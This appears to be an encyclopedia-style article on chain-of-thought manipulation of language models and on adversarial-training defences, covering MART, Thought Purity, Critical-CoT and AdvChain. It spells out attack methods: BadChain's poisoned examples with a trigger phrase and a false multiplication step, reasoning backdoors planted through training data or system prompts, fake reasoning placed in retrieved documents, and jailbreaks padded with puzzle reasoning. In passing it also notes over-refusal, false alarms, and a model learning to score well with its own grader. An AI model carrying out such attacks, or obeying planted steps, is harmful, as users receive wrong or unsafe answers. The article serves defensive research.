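# Dynamic adversarial training against chain-of-thought manipulation in language models

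## Chain-of-thought manipulation and adversarial training: the basics

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. Such models do better at arithmetic, logic and coding when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Those steps are the model's chain of thought, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one before answering. Chain-of-thought manipulation is an attack that changes a model's answer or action by changing, imitating or steering this reasoning. One response is adversarial training, in which developers expose the model to attacks during training and reward it for resisting them. The training is dynamic when it keeps adding new attacks that target the current version of the model.

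### How the reasoning reaches the answer

Write *x* for the prompt, *r* for the chain of thought, *y* for the answer and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability that the model writes a given chain and then a given answer splits into two factors:

$$p_\theta(r, y \mid x) = p_\theta(r \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$$

The factor $p_\theta(r \mid x)$ is the probability of the reasoning given the prompt, and $p_\theta(y \mid x, r)$ is the probability of the answer given the prompt and the reasoning. The model therefore uses its earlier reasoning as input to its answer, along with the question. Nothing in this factorization marks a false step as false, so an attacker who can insert one into $r$ can influence $y$ without changing the question.

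*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoors that work through reasoning, describes attacks of this sort. In one, the attacker slips a small error into the early steps, and the later steps carry it through to a coherent but wrong result. In another, the attacker gets the model to commit to an answer before it reasons, and its reasoning then tends to settle on that answer even when it is wrong.

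However, a model's chain of thought does not fully determine its answer, and models sometimes write a bad step and then answer as if they had not. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) reports that false links planted in the training data often appeared in a model's thoughts but much less often in its answers. In one setup, a planted link appeared in the thoughts for 92.5% of the relevant samples, but only 15.63% of the answers were poisoned, even though the model was tested on its training examples, where an attack should work best.

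### Where the attacker acts

An attacker can interfere with a model's reasoning at four places. One is the **examples in the prompt**. People often put a few solved problems before a question to show the model how to proceed, and an attacker who can alter them can teach the model an incorrect reasoning step.

Attackers can also tamper with the **training data** to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until its trigger (a word, symbol, phrase or condition) appears in the input. The backdoor in *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the answer unchanged but makes the reasoning longer, by a factor of more than 17 on a set of competition mathematics problems, so the victim pays for the extra computing time and sees nothing wrong in the output. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes reasoning patterns that carry over from the tampered training tasks to entirely different ones,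 so the poisoned data need not concern the task under attack.

A third way to attack a model is through **outside text**, which it reads when it searches the web or a document store. Text containing instructions that conflict with what the developer or user wants is a prompt injection, and text that mimics the model's own reasoning is a fake chain of thought. Hu and colleagues describe an attacker who fills a document store with pages that copy the model's reasoning style, which makes the model more likely to accept the pages' false content. Other attackers hide decoy puzzles in retrieved documents, and the model spends its effort solving them.

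Lastly, the attacker can be the user, who steers the reasoning through **the request itself**. For example, the user can induce the model to answer before it thinks, or append text to the question that makes some reasoning models skip their reasoning entirely.

Hu and colleagues instead classify attacks by what happens to the model's reasoning. In "associative" attacks, the trigger leads straight to the output and the model bypasses its reasoning. In "passive" attacks, the model follows a rule that the attacker has embedded. In "active" attacks, it generalises a flawed pattern from examples. This classification works well for studying attacks but is less useful for designing a training defence, because it puts attacks that need access to the training data in the same class as attacks that need only typed input. In terms of the formula above, tampered examples, outside text and steering requests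 all change *x*, and a defender can include such changes in training. Poisoned training data changes θ, and the defender may not know which input will reveal the change.

### A worked case: BadChain

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attack through prompt examples. One of its solved examples asks how many cars are in a car park that holds three when two more arrive. The correct solution is 3 + 2 = 5. The poisoned copy adds a rare, unrelated phrase to the end of the question and a line to the solution that repeats the phrase and multiplies the result by 2.1, giving 10.5. For GPT-4 on school arithmetic, Xiang and colleagues poisoned four of the eight examples in this way and left the other four correct, without the phrase.

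When a new question follows these examples in the prompt, the model solves it as usual unless the phrase is present. If it is, the model typically works through the problem correctly and then copies the extra step. Asked for five plus two, a model that has picked up the pattern gets 7, multiplies it by 2.1, and answers 14.7. The attacker does not alter the model or its training data, but does need access to the user's prompt to poison the examples and add the trigger. Xiang and colleagues have in mind a dishonest prompt-writing service or someone who intercepts the prompt.

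Xiang and colleagues tested BadChain on six sets of reasoning problems with four models. On average it succeeded in 76.6% of cases on Llama 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on PaLM 2 and 97.0% on GPT-4. An older attack, which adds the trigger and changes the answer in the examples but inserts no step between them, never got above 18.3%. When asked what the trigger phrase meant, GPT-4 usually answered after BadChain that it called for an extra operation on the result, but after the older attack it found no significant role for the phrase. The false step gives a reason for the false answer, and without that reason the trigger mostly has no effect.

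Xiang and colleagues also conclude that better reasoners are easier to fool, since GPT-4 was both the most accurate of the four models and the most vulnerable. Four models from 2023 are weak evidence for a general rule, but a second result also supports the conclusion. Sampling ten answers and taking the majority normally improves reasoning, yet the attack did as well or better with this technique than without it in 41 of 48 combinations of model, task and trigger type.

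Simple repairs to the prompt weakened the attack but also made the model less accurate. Shuffling the steps inside each example cut the attack's success against GPT-4 on school arithmetic from 97.0% to 37.7%, but accuracy on untampered prompts fell from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling all the words in the steps cut the attack's success to 0.4%, but accuracy fell to 53.5%. Defences that inspect the training data cannot detect this attack, because it tampers with the prompt instead. These limitations are a large part of the case for changing the model's own behaviour through training.

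### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard formulation is older than chain-of-thought attacks and comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture, invisible to a person, make a classifier see something else. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a minimum over a maximum. In two lines, with the attacker's part first, it comes to this:

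$$W_\theta(x, y) \;=\; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

$$\text{choose } \theta \text{ to minimise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\; W_\theta(x, y)$$

In the formula:

- θ stands for the parameters of the model under training, as before.
- The pair (*x*, *y*) is an input with its correct output, and 𝒟 is the distribution from which such pairs come. The sign 𝔼 means the average over that distribution.
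- δ is the change that the attacker makes to the input, and 𝒮 is the set of changes that the attacker may make.
- *L* is the loss, a number that is high when the model, given the altered input *x* + δ, does badly at producing *y*.

In the first line, the attacker picks the allowed change to each input that gives the highest loss, *W*. In the second, the defender adjusts θ to lower the average of these losses. To find the worst change, Mądry and colleagues nudged the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moved the picture back into the allowed set if it had left, and repeated. They then trained the network on the altered pictures. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs against the strongest attacks they tested.

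The formula is attractive because it offers a guarantee that if the worst-case loss over 𝒮 is small, no allowed attack can fool the model. But the guarantee doesn't cover changes outside 𝒮, and it assumes that the search found the worst case. Mądry and colleagues had good experimental evidence for this assumption in images, but no proof.

For language models, the attacker can't add a small number to a word, so *x* + δ means the prompt after the attacker has altered it, and 𝒮 becomes a collection of rewordings, insertions and planted passages with no clear boundary. Another language model often searches this set for attacks. The loss also changes. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its own attempts, the reward may depend on the final answer alone (an outcome reward) or on the content or form of the reasoning (a process reward).

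Another gap is that the formula only models an attacker who alters an input. A backdoor already in θ can survive training if the changes the defender tries don't include its trigger, because the loss on that trigger then never enters the maximum.

### Static lists, rounds and self-play

A hypothetical example shows why the attacks have to change. Suppose there are three alterations to one question, with losses of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.7. The attacker picks the one with a loss of 1.5, and the defender trains on it until its loss is 0.3. If the other two losses haven't changed, the worst loss is now 0.7, from an alteration the defender has not trained on.

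Static adversarial training does not account for this. Developers draw up a set of attacks in advance and use it throughout training. This takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it replaces the maximum in the formula with a maximum, or simply an average, over a fixed list of attacks.

Training in rounds means generating new attacks in each round. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is an early example for language models. Ge and colleagues started an attacker and a target from the same 65-billion-parameter model, and trained the attacker on about 1,700 hand-written hostile prompts to produce more prompts like the one it was given. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on the prompts that had worked in the previous round, and the target answered them. Two scoring models rated every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Ge and colleagues then trained the attacker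 on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the target on its own answers that scored well on both measures. *MART* concerns harmful requests to a model that does not reason at length, so it is not evidence about chains of thought.

The share of answers that the safety model judged unsafe fell as follows:

| Test prompts | No rounds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
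| Held-out prompts of the same categories and styles | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| An outside set of hostile prompts | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

The bottom row shows that the attacker did slightly better in round 2 than in round 1, even though the target had improved. By round 4, only about a tenth of the attacker's prompts worked, too few to train on, and Ge and colleagues stopped there.

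The 84.7% fall in violations on the held-out prompts probably overstates the method's benefit. The same safety model chose the training answers and graded the result, and a target model can learn to produce answers that its grader scores well. Human raters, who had no part in the selection, saw violations drop from 17.2% to 8.0%, a little over half. That is still a real improvement from a modest number of hand-written prompts. Later work on multi-turn attacks, such as *MTSA* (2025), uses the method as a baseline.

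Continuous self-play trains the attacker and defender after each exchange instead of in batches. The attacker writes an attack, the defender responds, and the result is used to train both, so the next attack meets a slightly different defender. A single model may play both parts. Ge and colleagues also trained both sides, but in rounds, so the main difference is how quickly each side adapts to the other. In either scheme, the defender sees only the attacks that the attacker produces. If the attacker settles on a few tricks that work, the defender gets very good at resisting those but gets no practice against others.

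Some papers use "dynamic" in a different sense from the one used here. Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025) write in *Thought Purity* that their training teaches models to "dynamically identify and isolate malicious logic", meaning that the model notices a bad step in the middle of an answer and recovers before the end. By the definition used here, their training is static, because the attacks in the training data come from a simulation prepared beforehand and no attacker adapts to the model as it improves.

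### Two senses of "unseen"

Claims that a defence holds against unseen attacks are common, but they vary in strength. The weaker claim is that the defence holds against a **new wording of a known kind** of attack. For example, a model trained against one odd string of characters as a trigger is given another odd string, or a model trained on hostile questions is given hostile questions by a different author. The stronger claim is that the defence holds against a **new kind of trigger**, as when a model trained on odd strings is given a trigger that consists of a writing style or a sentence structure. Liu and colleagues used a trigger of this kind, writing polite instructions in unusually bookish vocabulary that seem to come from a fussy user.

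MART provides evidence on both. The top two rows of the table show tests on new wordings, where the protection carried over well, though slightly less to the outside set than to the held-out prompts. For comparison, Ge and colleagues also trained the target on a different kind of attack, in which an optimisation procedure appends an ungrammatical string to a harmful request. These attacks did the most damage in the first round and became much less effective afterwards, apparently because the strings are so easy to recognise. Training on them brought only mediocre gains against hostile prompts in ordinary language, because the model had learned to spot the strings.

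This fits a general point about adversarial training in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), which notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against "novel kinds of attacks". In the formula, a new wording still belongs to 𝒮, but a new kind of trigger may not. Results on unseen attacks are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the training set contained.

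### What the experiments measure

The **attack success rate** is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack achieves its aim. Papers define that aim differently, so their rates can seldom be compared safely. Xiang and colleagues report two rates. The looser one counts every case in which the model takes up the planted step and responds accordingly. The stricter one counts only cases in which the final answer is exactly the one the attacker wanted, which also requires the model to get the rest of the calculation right. With a meaningless string as the trigger, the attack on GPT-4 in competition mathematics has a success rate of 82.4% on the looser measure and 47.1% on the stricter one. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reasoning runs to more than twice its normal median length.

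A success rate based only on answers can also miss an attack completely. Hu and colleagues point out that the rate would be close to zero for a backdoor that inflates the reasoning but leaves the answer correct.

**Clean accuracy** is the share of correct answers when no attack is present. Attackers want it unchanged so that nobody notices the attack. Under BadChain with the same trigger, GPT-4 still solved 90.9% of untriggered school arithmetic problems, compared with 91.2% without the attack. Defenders measure clean accuracy to see how much a defence reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, as with the shuffled examples.

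**Over-refusal** means refusing or flagging harmless requests as if they were attacks. It needs its own measure because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Xue and colleagues therefore distinguish three outcomes under attack: the model gives the attacker's answer, no answer, or the correct answer. The last two lower the attack success rate equally, but the correct answer is much better for the user. Ge and colleagues used their helpfulness score partly to keep the target model from becoming "over-conservative", but its helpfulness on their own harmless prompts still fell by 3 to 4% between the first and fourth rounds. On an outside set, it barely changed. Since a helpfulness score is only an indirect check on over-refusal, it is better to count refusals of harmless requests directly. These should preferably include requests that resemble attacks, which a model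 with this training is most likely to get wrong.

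## Training on planted triggers: Thought Purity and Critical-CoT

A developer can train a model to resist BadChain by planting triggers in ordinary questions, writing out the false steps the triggers are meant to produce, and teaching the model to leave those steps out. Xue and colleagues did this in *Thought Purity* by rewarding the model's own attempts. In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) had a second model write good responses for the defended model to imitate. Both defences are static. The gains were small for *Thought Purity* and very large for *Critical-CoT*, although it is unclear how new the test triggers were in *Critical-CoT*.

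### The practice attacks in Thought Purity

Xue and colleagues started with questions that had known answers and paired each one with a chain of reasoning. When a dataset didn't include reasoning, they had GPT-4o write it, giving the model the correct answer so that the reasoning would lead to it.

They then simulated BadChain on this material, placing the trigger before, inside or after the question. The procedure can produce clean examples, examples in which the attack succeeds, and examples in which the answer is correct despite the trigger. Developers can mix these to suit the reward.

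The last step adds labels. A warning tag, labeled "suspect", goes before the reasoning. A pair of isolation tags, labeled "harm", goes around the false step so that the model can learn to skip it. The trigger in the question gets no label, because Xue and colleagues feared that the model would otherwise just learn to print the warning whenever a particular string appeared.

One of their tasks, Letter, asks for the last letters of several words. For "Water Light Night" the correct answer is "rtt". In the attacked version, the question begins with the emoticon `@_@`, and an extra step at the end reverses the result to "ttr". The labelled version has the warning tag before the first step and the isolation tags around the reversal.

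Yet this labelled example ends with the attacker's answer, "ttr", and every other attacked example in the paper's appendix also ends with the attacker's answer. Xue and colleagues intend them as negative examples that show what an attack looks like, and the instruction above the Letter example asks for the correct result. But the model is still shown a response that flags the false step and then follows it, which is the lowest level on the paper's own scale of defence.

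### Rewarding attempts with GRPO

Xue and colleagues trained the models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that the company DeepSeek used for its reasoning models. The model writes *G* attempts at the same prompt, and attempt *i* earns a reward $R_i$. GRPO then compares each reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

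Here $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt *i*, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's rewards are. Training adjusts θ so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Older methods usually train a separate model to estimate the expected reward for each prompt. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves computation.

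In Thought Purity the reward has two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + R_{\text{process}}$$

The outcome part of the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, whether the response contains both reasoning and an answer, and how many steps it has. The process part rewards the warning tag, words of warning in the text, and non-empty isolation tags. Rewarding these features risks teaching the model to produce them without reasoning any better.

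Suppose that a correct answer earns one point and a warning earns another (these weights are invented). Four attempts at a question with a trigger might turn out as follows:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, correct answer | 2 | 1.41 |
| No warning, correct answer | 1 | 0 |
| Warning, attacker's answer | 1 | 0 |
| No warning, attacker's answer | 0 | −1.41 |

Training rightly encourages the top attempt and discourages the bottom one, but it treats the middle two alike, although only one gives the user a correct answer. Other weights would change the numbers, but as long as the two parts are added together, a warning can make up for some or all of what a wrong answer loses.

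The outcome part of the reward, used alone, has a different weakness. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered only 2% of attacked Letter questions correctly. At that rate, about 85% of groups of eight attempts would contain no correct answer, so a reward for correctness would have nothing to reinforce. Rewarding warnings gives partial credit to attempts that include a warning but reach the wrong answer.

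### Small and uneven gains

Xue and colleagues tested two reasoning models with eight billion parameters each, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and Qwen3-8B. Besides Letter, the tasks were multiple-choice questions of common sense (CSQA), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and yes-or-no questions of fact (StrategyQA). For comparison they also trained each model with a reward for its answers alone. The table gives the share of correct answers:

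| Task and model | No attack, untrained | Attack, untrained | Attack, answer reward only | Attack, Thought Purity | Cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, DeepSeek | 61.33% | 13.33% | 12.67% | 14.00% | 1.40% |
| Letter, Qwen3 | 74.00% | 2.00% | 1.33% | 4.00% | 2.78% |
| CSQA, DeepSeek | 67.81% | 52.83% | 49.41% | 54.05% | 8.14% |
| CSQA, Qwen3 | 82.39% | 27.52% | 24.24% | 29.89% | 4.32% |
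| GSM8K, DeepSeek | 76.95% | 49.28% | 51.32% | 52.92% | 13.15% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 | 85.82% | 21.76% | 15.09% | 24.49% | 4.26% |
| StrategyQA, DeepSeek | 69.79% | 53.71% | 48.12% | 54.93% | 7.59% |
| StrategyQA, Qwen3 | 73.12% | 34.06% | 32.14% | 39.39% | 13.65% |

The cure rate is the authors' measure of how much of the lost accuracy the training brings back. For Qwen3 on school arithmetic it comes to:

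$$\frac{24.49 - 21.76}{85.82 - 21.76} = \frac{2.73}{64.06} \approx 4.26\%$$

The attack lowered the model's accuracy by 64 percentage points, and the training recovered fewer than three of them. Accuracy under attack rose in all eight rows, which suggests a real but very small effect. Letter has 150 test questions, so the DeepSeek model's rise from 13.33% to 14.00% amounts to one more correct answer.

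These gains also come from tests that use the same trigger, `@_@`, as the training prompts in the appendix. They therefore show how well the models resist a familiar string, which is easier than resisting a new wording.

Attack success results were mixed. For the DeepSeek model on Letter, the looser rate, which counts responses that take up the planted step, rose from 47.33% to 51.33%, while the stricter rate, which counts responses that give the attacker's exact answer, fell from 20% to 12%. The looser rate may have risen because the trained model copies the false step into its isolation tags, where a simple check would still count it. The fall in the stricter rate is also weak evidence that the training helped, because Xue and colleagues saw that rate fall on Letter, to 17.33%, even when they reversed the rewards so that the model was rewarded more for following the attack.

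On StrategyQA, the stricter rate hardly measures the attack. The planted step flips a yes-or-no answer, so the attacker's answer is the wrong answer, and any ordinary mistake counts as a success for the attack. For both reasoning models, accuracy under attack and the stricter rate add up to between 99.7% and 100%, whichever training they had. This is also how the stricter rate for the untrained DeepSeek model (46.03%) can be higher than the looser one (38.52%).

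Rewarding only correct answers lowered accuracy under attack in seven of the eight rows. The largest drop was for Qwen3 on school arithmetic, from 21.76% to 15.09%. Making a model better at the task usually didn't make it harder to mislead here. But when Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model without long reasoning, the same reward raised accuracy under attack on three of the four tasks. Among the untrained models, Qwen3 beat the DeepSeek model on all four tasks without the attack but did worse on all four with it, which fits the earlier finding that better reasoners are easier to fool.

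The models' responses may explain why the training helped so little. Ideally, a model would give a warning and leave out the false step, but Xue and colleagues report that this rarely happened. In some responses, the model flagged the attack but still gave the wrong answer, as in the appendix examples. In others, it skipped the false step in its reasoning but still printed it, so a separate script would have to remove it.

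None of the paper's five measures counts warnings on clean questions, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Without the attack, the two reasoning models' accuracy stayed within two points of the original or improved, but a model could score just as well while attaching the warning tag to every question.

### Critical-CoT: good responses to imitate

Truong and Le defend against both poisoned examples in the prompt and backdoors that an attacker has fine-tuned into the model's parameters. They assume a defender who can retrain the model but doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor and can't edit the prompts that users or attackers send.

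To train against poisoned examples, Truong and Le built BadChain prompts, each with one poisoned example and a second question that carried the same trigger. They gave these prompts to a clean helper model, Qwen3, along with a long security notice with instructions to point out any step the problem doesn't need, explain what is wrong with it, identify the trigger if there is one, and then solve the second question afresh. They then deleted the notice and trained the defender on the poisoned prompts and the helper's responses, so that it learned to respond as if the notice were there.

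When the backdoor is in the model's parameters, there are no poisoned examples to inspect. Each training question has only a trigger added at a random position, and the training response identifies the odd words, ignores them and solves the problem. One model trained this way was given a problem about a woman who sells duck eggs. Its response identifies "Just so you know" as irrelevant, ignores it and reaches the correct answer, $18.

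The triggers come from a list of about 50 and are of three types: character strings such as `@_@`, special phrases such as "In arcane parlance", and natural phrases such as "What do you think?". Truong and Le draw from the list at random, so the training lowers the average loss over the list rather than the worst-case loss.

### Two stages of training

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the responses in the training data token by token. Half the data is clean questions with ordinary answers. Without them, the model would soon start to find backdoors in clean questions too.

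The second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt *x*, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). For an attacked prompt, the preferred response is the defensive one, and the rejected response follows the false step to the wrong answer. For a clean prompt, the preferred response is the plain solution, and the rejected one raises a false alarm. The loss for one pair is:

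$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta^{+} - \Delta^{-})\big), \qquad \Delta^{\pm} = \log \frac{p_\theta(y^{\pm} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{\pm} \mid x)}$$

In the formula:

- $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, which training leaves as it is.
- $\Delta^{+}$ and $\Delta^{-}$ measure how much more likely each response has become since then. A negative value means that it has become less likely.
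- σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.
- β sets how strongly a given difference counts.

If training starts from the reference model, both values of Δ are zero and the loss is 0.69. If Δ then rises to 1 for the preferred response and falls to −1 for the rejected one, the loss with β = 1 falls to 0.13. Training can lower the loss by making the preferred response more likely, the rejected one less likely, or both. Unlike GRPO, DPO doesn't need the model to generate new responses during training, since both responses already exist.

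### What the training achieved

Truong and Le tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and the older, weaker LLaMA-2-13B. The table shows how often the false step appeared in the reasoning and how often the answer was correct. The figures with the defence are for school arithmetic, but they give a single figure without the defence for each model and attack.

| Model and attack | False step, no defence | False step, defence | Correct, no defence | Correct, defence |
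|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, poisoned examples | 81.85% | 0.42% | 9.7% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3, poisoned examples | 86.7% | 0.51% | 7.8% | 95.9% |
| LLaMA-2, poisoned examples | 83.7% | 0.58% | 8.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-OSS, poisoned parameters | 97.91% | 0.61% | 2.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3, poisoned parameters | 98.94% | 0.59% | 1.1% | 91.7% |
| LLaMA-2, poisoned parameters | 83.84% | 0.32% | 5.1% | 38.2% |

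LLaMA-2 solves only 43.4% of these problems without any attack, so its 41.8% is close to a full recovery. The lower accuracy of GPT-OSS with poisoned parameters comes mostly from the attacker's training, which the defence can't undo. After the poisoning, that model got only 74.4% right even on questions without a trigger.

By Xue and colleagues' formula, Qwen3-14B has a cure rate of about 98% against poisoned examples in Critical-CoT, compared with 4.26% for Qwen3-8B in Thought Purity. The two experiments differ in model size, prompts and triggers, and Truong and Le did not include Thought Purity among the five defences they compared with their own. But the gap is too large for differences in set-up alone to explain. GRPO can reinforce a good response only if the model already produces it occasionally, and in Thought Purity the best responses were rare. Critical-CoT supplies the model with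 ready-made responses of this kind, which end with the correct answer.

The five defences in the comparison show how hard the attack is to stop by other means. Chain-of-Scrutiny, which asks the model to look for contradictions between its reasoning and its answer, left the false step in 63.8% of GPT-OSS's responses to school arithmetic. In one of Truong and Le's examples, the model works out that a boy has nine toys, then multiplies by five because the trigger phrase is present, and gets 45. When asked to check its work, it finds no contradiction, because the answer does follow from the steps. A filter that removes statistically surprising words did no better, at 64.8%. Shuffling all the words in the reasoning lowered the rate to 2.2%, but accuracy on clean questions fell to 31.6%.

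For poisoned parameters, it's less clear that the defense works because the model has learned to look for triggers. LLaMA-2 named the trigger in only 79.0% of attacked arithmetic questions, yet the false step appeared in just 0.32% of its responses, so the model almost always avoided the false step even when it missed the trigger. The additional training probably weakened the link between trigger and false step directly. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean questions might do the same, and Truong and Le concede that it is "potentially effective" here. But they appear to have compared it with Critical-CoT only on attacks that put poisoned examples in the prompt, where the parameters contain no backdoor to remove. In that comparison, clean fine-tuning made the false step slightly more common, at 90.1% instead of 86.7%. Testing clean fine-tuning against poisoned parameters would show how much Critical-CoT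 adds.

### What each stage contributes

Truong and Le also ran each training stage without the other. Their figures match those for GPT-OSS on school arithmetic with poisoned examples:

| Training | Names the false step | Correct under attack | Correct without attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 9.7% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Supervised only | 92.6% | 87.9% | 76.5% | 13.4% |
| DPO only | 24.3% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 0.3% |
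| Both | 98.9% | 92.2% | 91.7% | 1.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model flagged 13.4% of clean questions as attacks and lost 17 points of ordinary accuracy. The second stage cut the false alarms to 1.0% and recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. This makes sense because its pairs partly serve to mark false alarms as the worse response.

Truong and Le conclude that both stages are necessary because a model trained with DPO alone lacks "sufficient defensive knowledge". The table only partly supports this. With DPO alone, the model seldom mentioned the false step, but it answered 91.7% of attacked questions correctly, half a percentage point below the full method, and raised fewer false alarms. It had apparently learned not to follow the false step, so the supervised stage mainly teaches it to report the step. These reports can help an operator detect tampered prompts, but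 they add little for a user who only wants the right answer.

The 1.0% may also be too favourable, because it comes from ordinary benchmark questions, few of which look like attacks. In a version of the defence that only adds the security notice to the prompt, with no training, LLaMA-2 identified the words "For Christmas" as a trigger in a problem about a boy who got toys from his parents. Truong and Le argue that such false alarms do no harm because the ignored words have no bearing on the answer. That holds for arithmetic, but in other tasks a phrase like "In your opinion" indicates what kind of answer the user wants, and a model that ignores it will answer a different question.

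### Transfer between tasks

The strongest evidence that the training generalizes comes from tests on a different task. Truong and Le trained models on arithmetic and tested them on commonsense multiple-choice questions, then did the reverse. The false step differs between the two tasks, since in arithmetic it multiplies the result by some number and in multiple choice it moves the answer to the next letter, such as from B to C.

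The models still named the false step in 89.9% to 96.6% of cases and the trigger in 87.8% to 95.8%. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 answered 86% to 90% of the attacked questions correctly. A model that had only memorised "ignore the multiplication at the end" would have failed this test, so these models must have learned something broader about steps that a problem doesn't call for.

Transfer between school arithmetic and competition mathematics was at least as good, with detection rates for the false step between 94.8% and 98.9%. Qwen3 correctly solved 98.8% of attacked competition problems after training on school arithmetic, but only 92.8% after training on competition problems. There is no obvious reason why training on a different dataset should help more than training on the same one, so differences of a few points in these results probably mean little.

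Only the task and the false step changed in these experiments. Truong and Le describe no change in the triggers, and the attack still put an odd phrase in the question and an extra step just before the answer.

### Were the test triggers new?

Truong and Le state that they tested with "unseen triggers", `@_@` and "In arcane parlance", that were not in the training set. But they also give these two as examples of the character strings and special phrases in the training set. Both statements can be true only if the examples illustrate the types of trigger and weren't themselves used in training. The appendix doesn't include the list of training triggers, which could have settled the question.

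They also tried "In your opinion" as a trigger on GPT-OSS with poisoned examples. The model named the trigger in 97.5% of cases, and the false step appeared in 0.45% of responses. The description of the training set doesn't include this phrase among its examples, but the appendix mentions it alongside "What do you think?" as a phrase that the defence trains the model to treat as conversational filler, so it too may have been in the training data.

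How much this matters depends on the attack. When the prompt contains poisoned examples, the false step is visible and a model can recognise a pointless multiplication whatever string comes with it, so the results would probably hold in a test with strings that are certain to be new. When the parameters are poisoned, the trigger in the question is the only visible clue, and a model that has practised on that trigger has a large advantage. For this second attack, the claim needs to be tested with new triggers before anyone relies on it.

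Truong and Le found no significant improvement from training on more than 10 to 20 triggers. The models may quickly learn a general rule about words that don't belong, or the test triggers may be too similar to the training triggers for the tests to show any benefit from greater variety.

Even if all the test triggers were new, they would be new wordings of known kinds of trigger, which is the weaker of the two senses of "unseen". In the abstract published with the conference version in July 2026, Truong and Le claim generalisation across domains and tasks, but not across kinds of trigger.

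### Triggers with no odd phrase

The authors acknowledge this limit. Their defence looks for "abnormal" triggers, and they did not investigate triggers defined by meaning, such as a topic or an intent. They add that existing attacks on reasoning mostly use explicit triggers. BadChain and similar attacks do, but Liu and colleagues had already built a reasoning backdoor triggered by writing style.

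A longer list of trigger phrases would not remove the limit. A backdoor could add a false step whenever a question concerns the dose of a medicine. Critical-CoT teaches the model to name the odd words, set them aside and solve what is left. But a question about doses has no odd words, and setting the topic aside would leave no question to answer. The model would have to notice that its reasoning goes wrong on one subject, and neither defence trains it to do that.

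Evidence from other backdoors suggests that the gap matters in practice. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing defences work against trigger words that are out of place but fail when the trigger suits its context. It predates Critical-CoT and so doesn't test it, but it describes the weakness that Truong and Le acknowledge.

The trigger can be outside the user's question. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* describes an attack in which a malicious developer hides the backdoor in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the question. The model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in its own reasoning. A defender that has learned to search the question for strange words will miss this trigger.

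*Thought-Transfer* argues that poisoned training examples are "comparatively easier to detect" when they contain an explicit trigger, false reasoning and a wrong answer together, because a developer can inspect the reasoning or check the answers against the correct ones. The practice attacks in both Thought Purity and Critical-CoT use this combination.

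## Training on reasoning that goes wrong and is corrected: AdvChain

Thought Purity and Critical-CoT both start from a trigger in the prompt. *AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) instead puts the adversarial material inside the reasoning. In each training sample, the reasoning takes a wrong turn, and the next step recognises and corrects the mistake. Zhu and colleagues want models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training, without refusing harmless requests.

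In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) padded harmful requests with long stretches of harmless puzzle reasoning. The attack succeeded in 94 to 100% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

### The snowball effect

Developers usually make reasoning models safer by fine-tuning them on reasoning that is sound throughout. Zhu and colleagues argue that this doesn't teach the model to recover from a bad step, because the training examples never show one being corrected. If the model later makes a small error, the error grows as further steps build on it, until the model complies with a harmful request. A needless doubt about a harmless request can grow in the same way until the model refuses. Zhu and colleagues call this the snowball effect.

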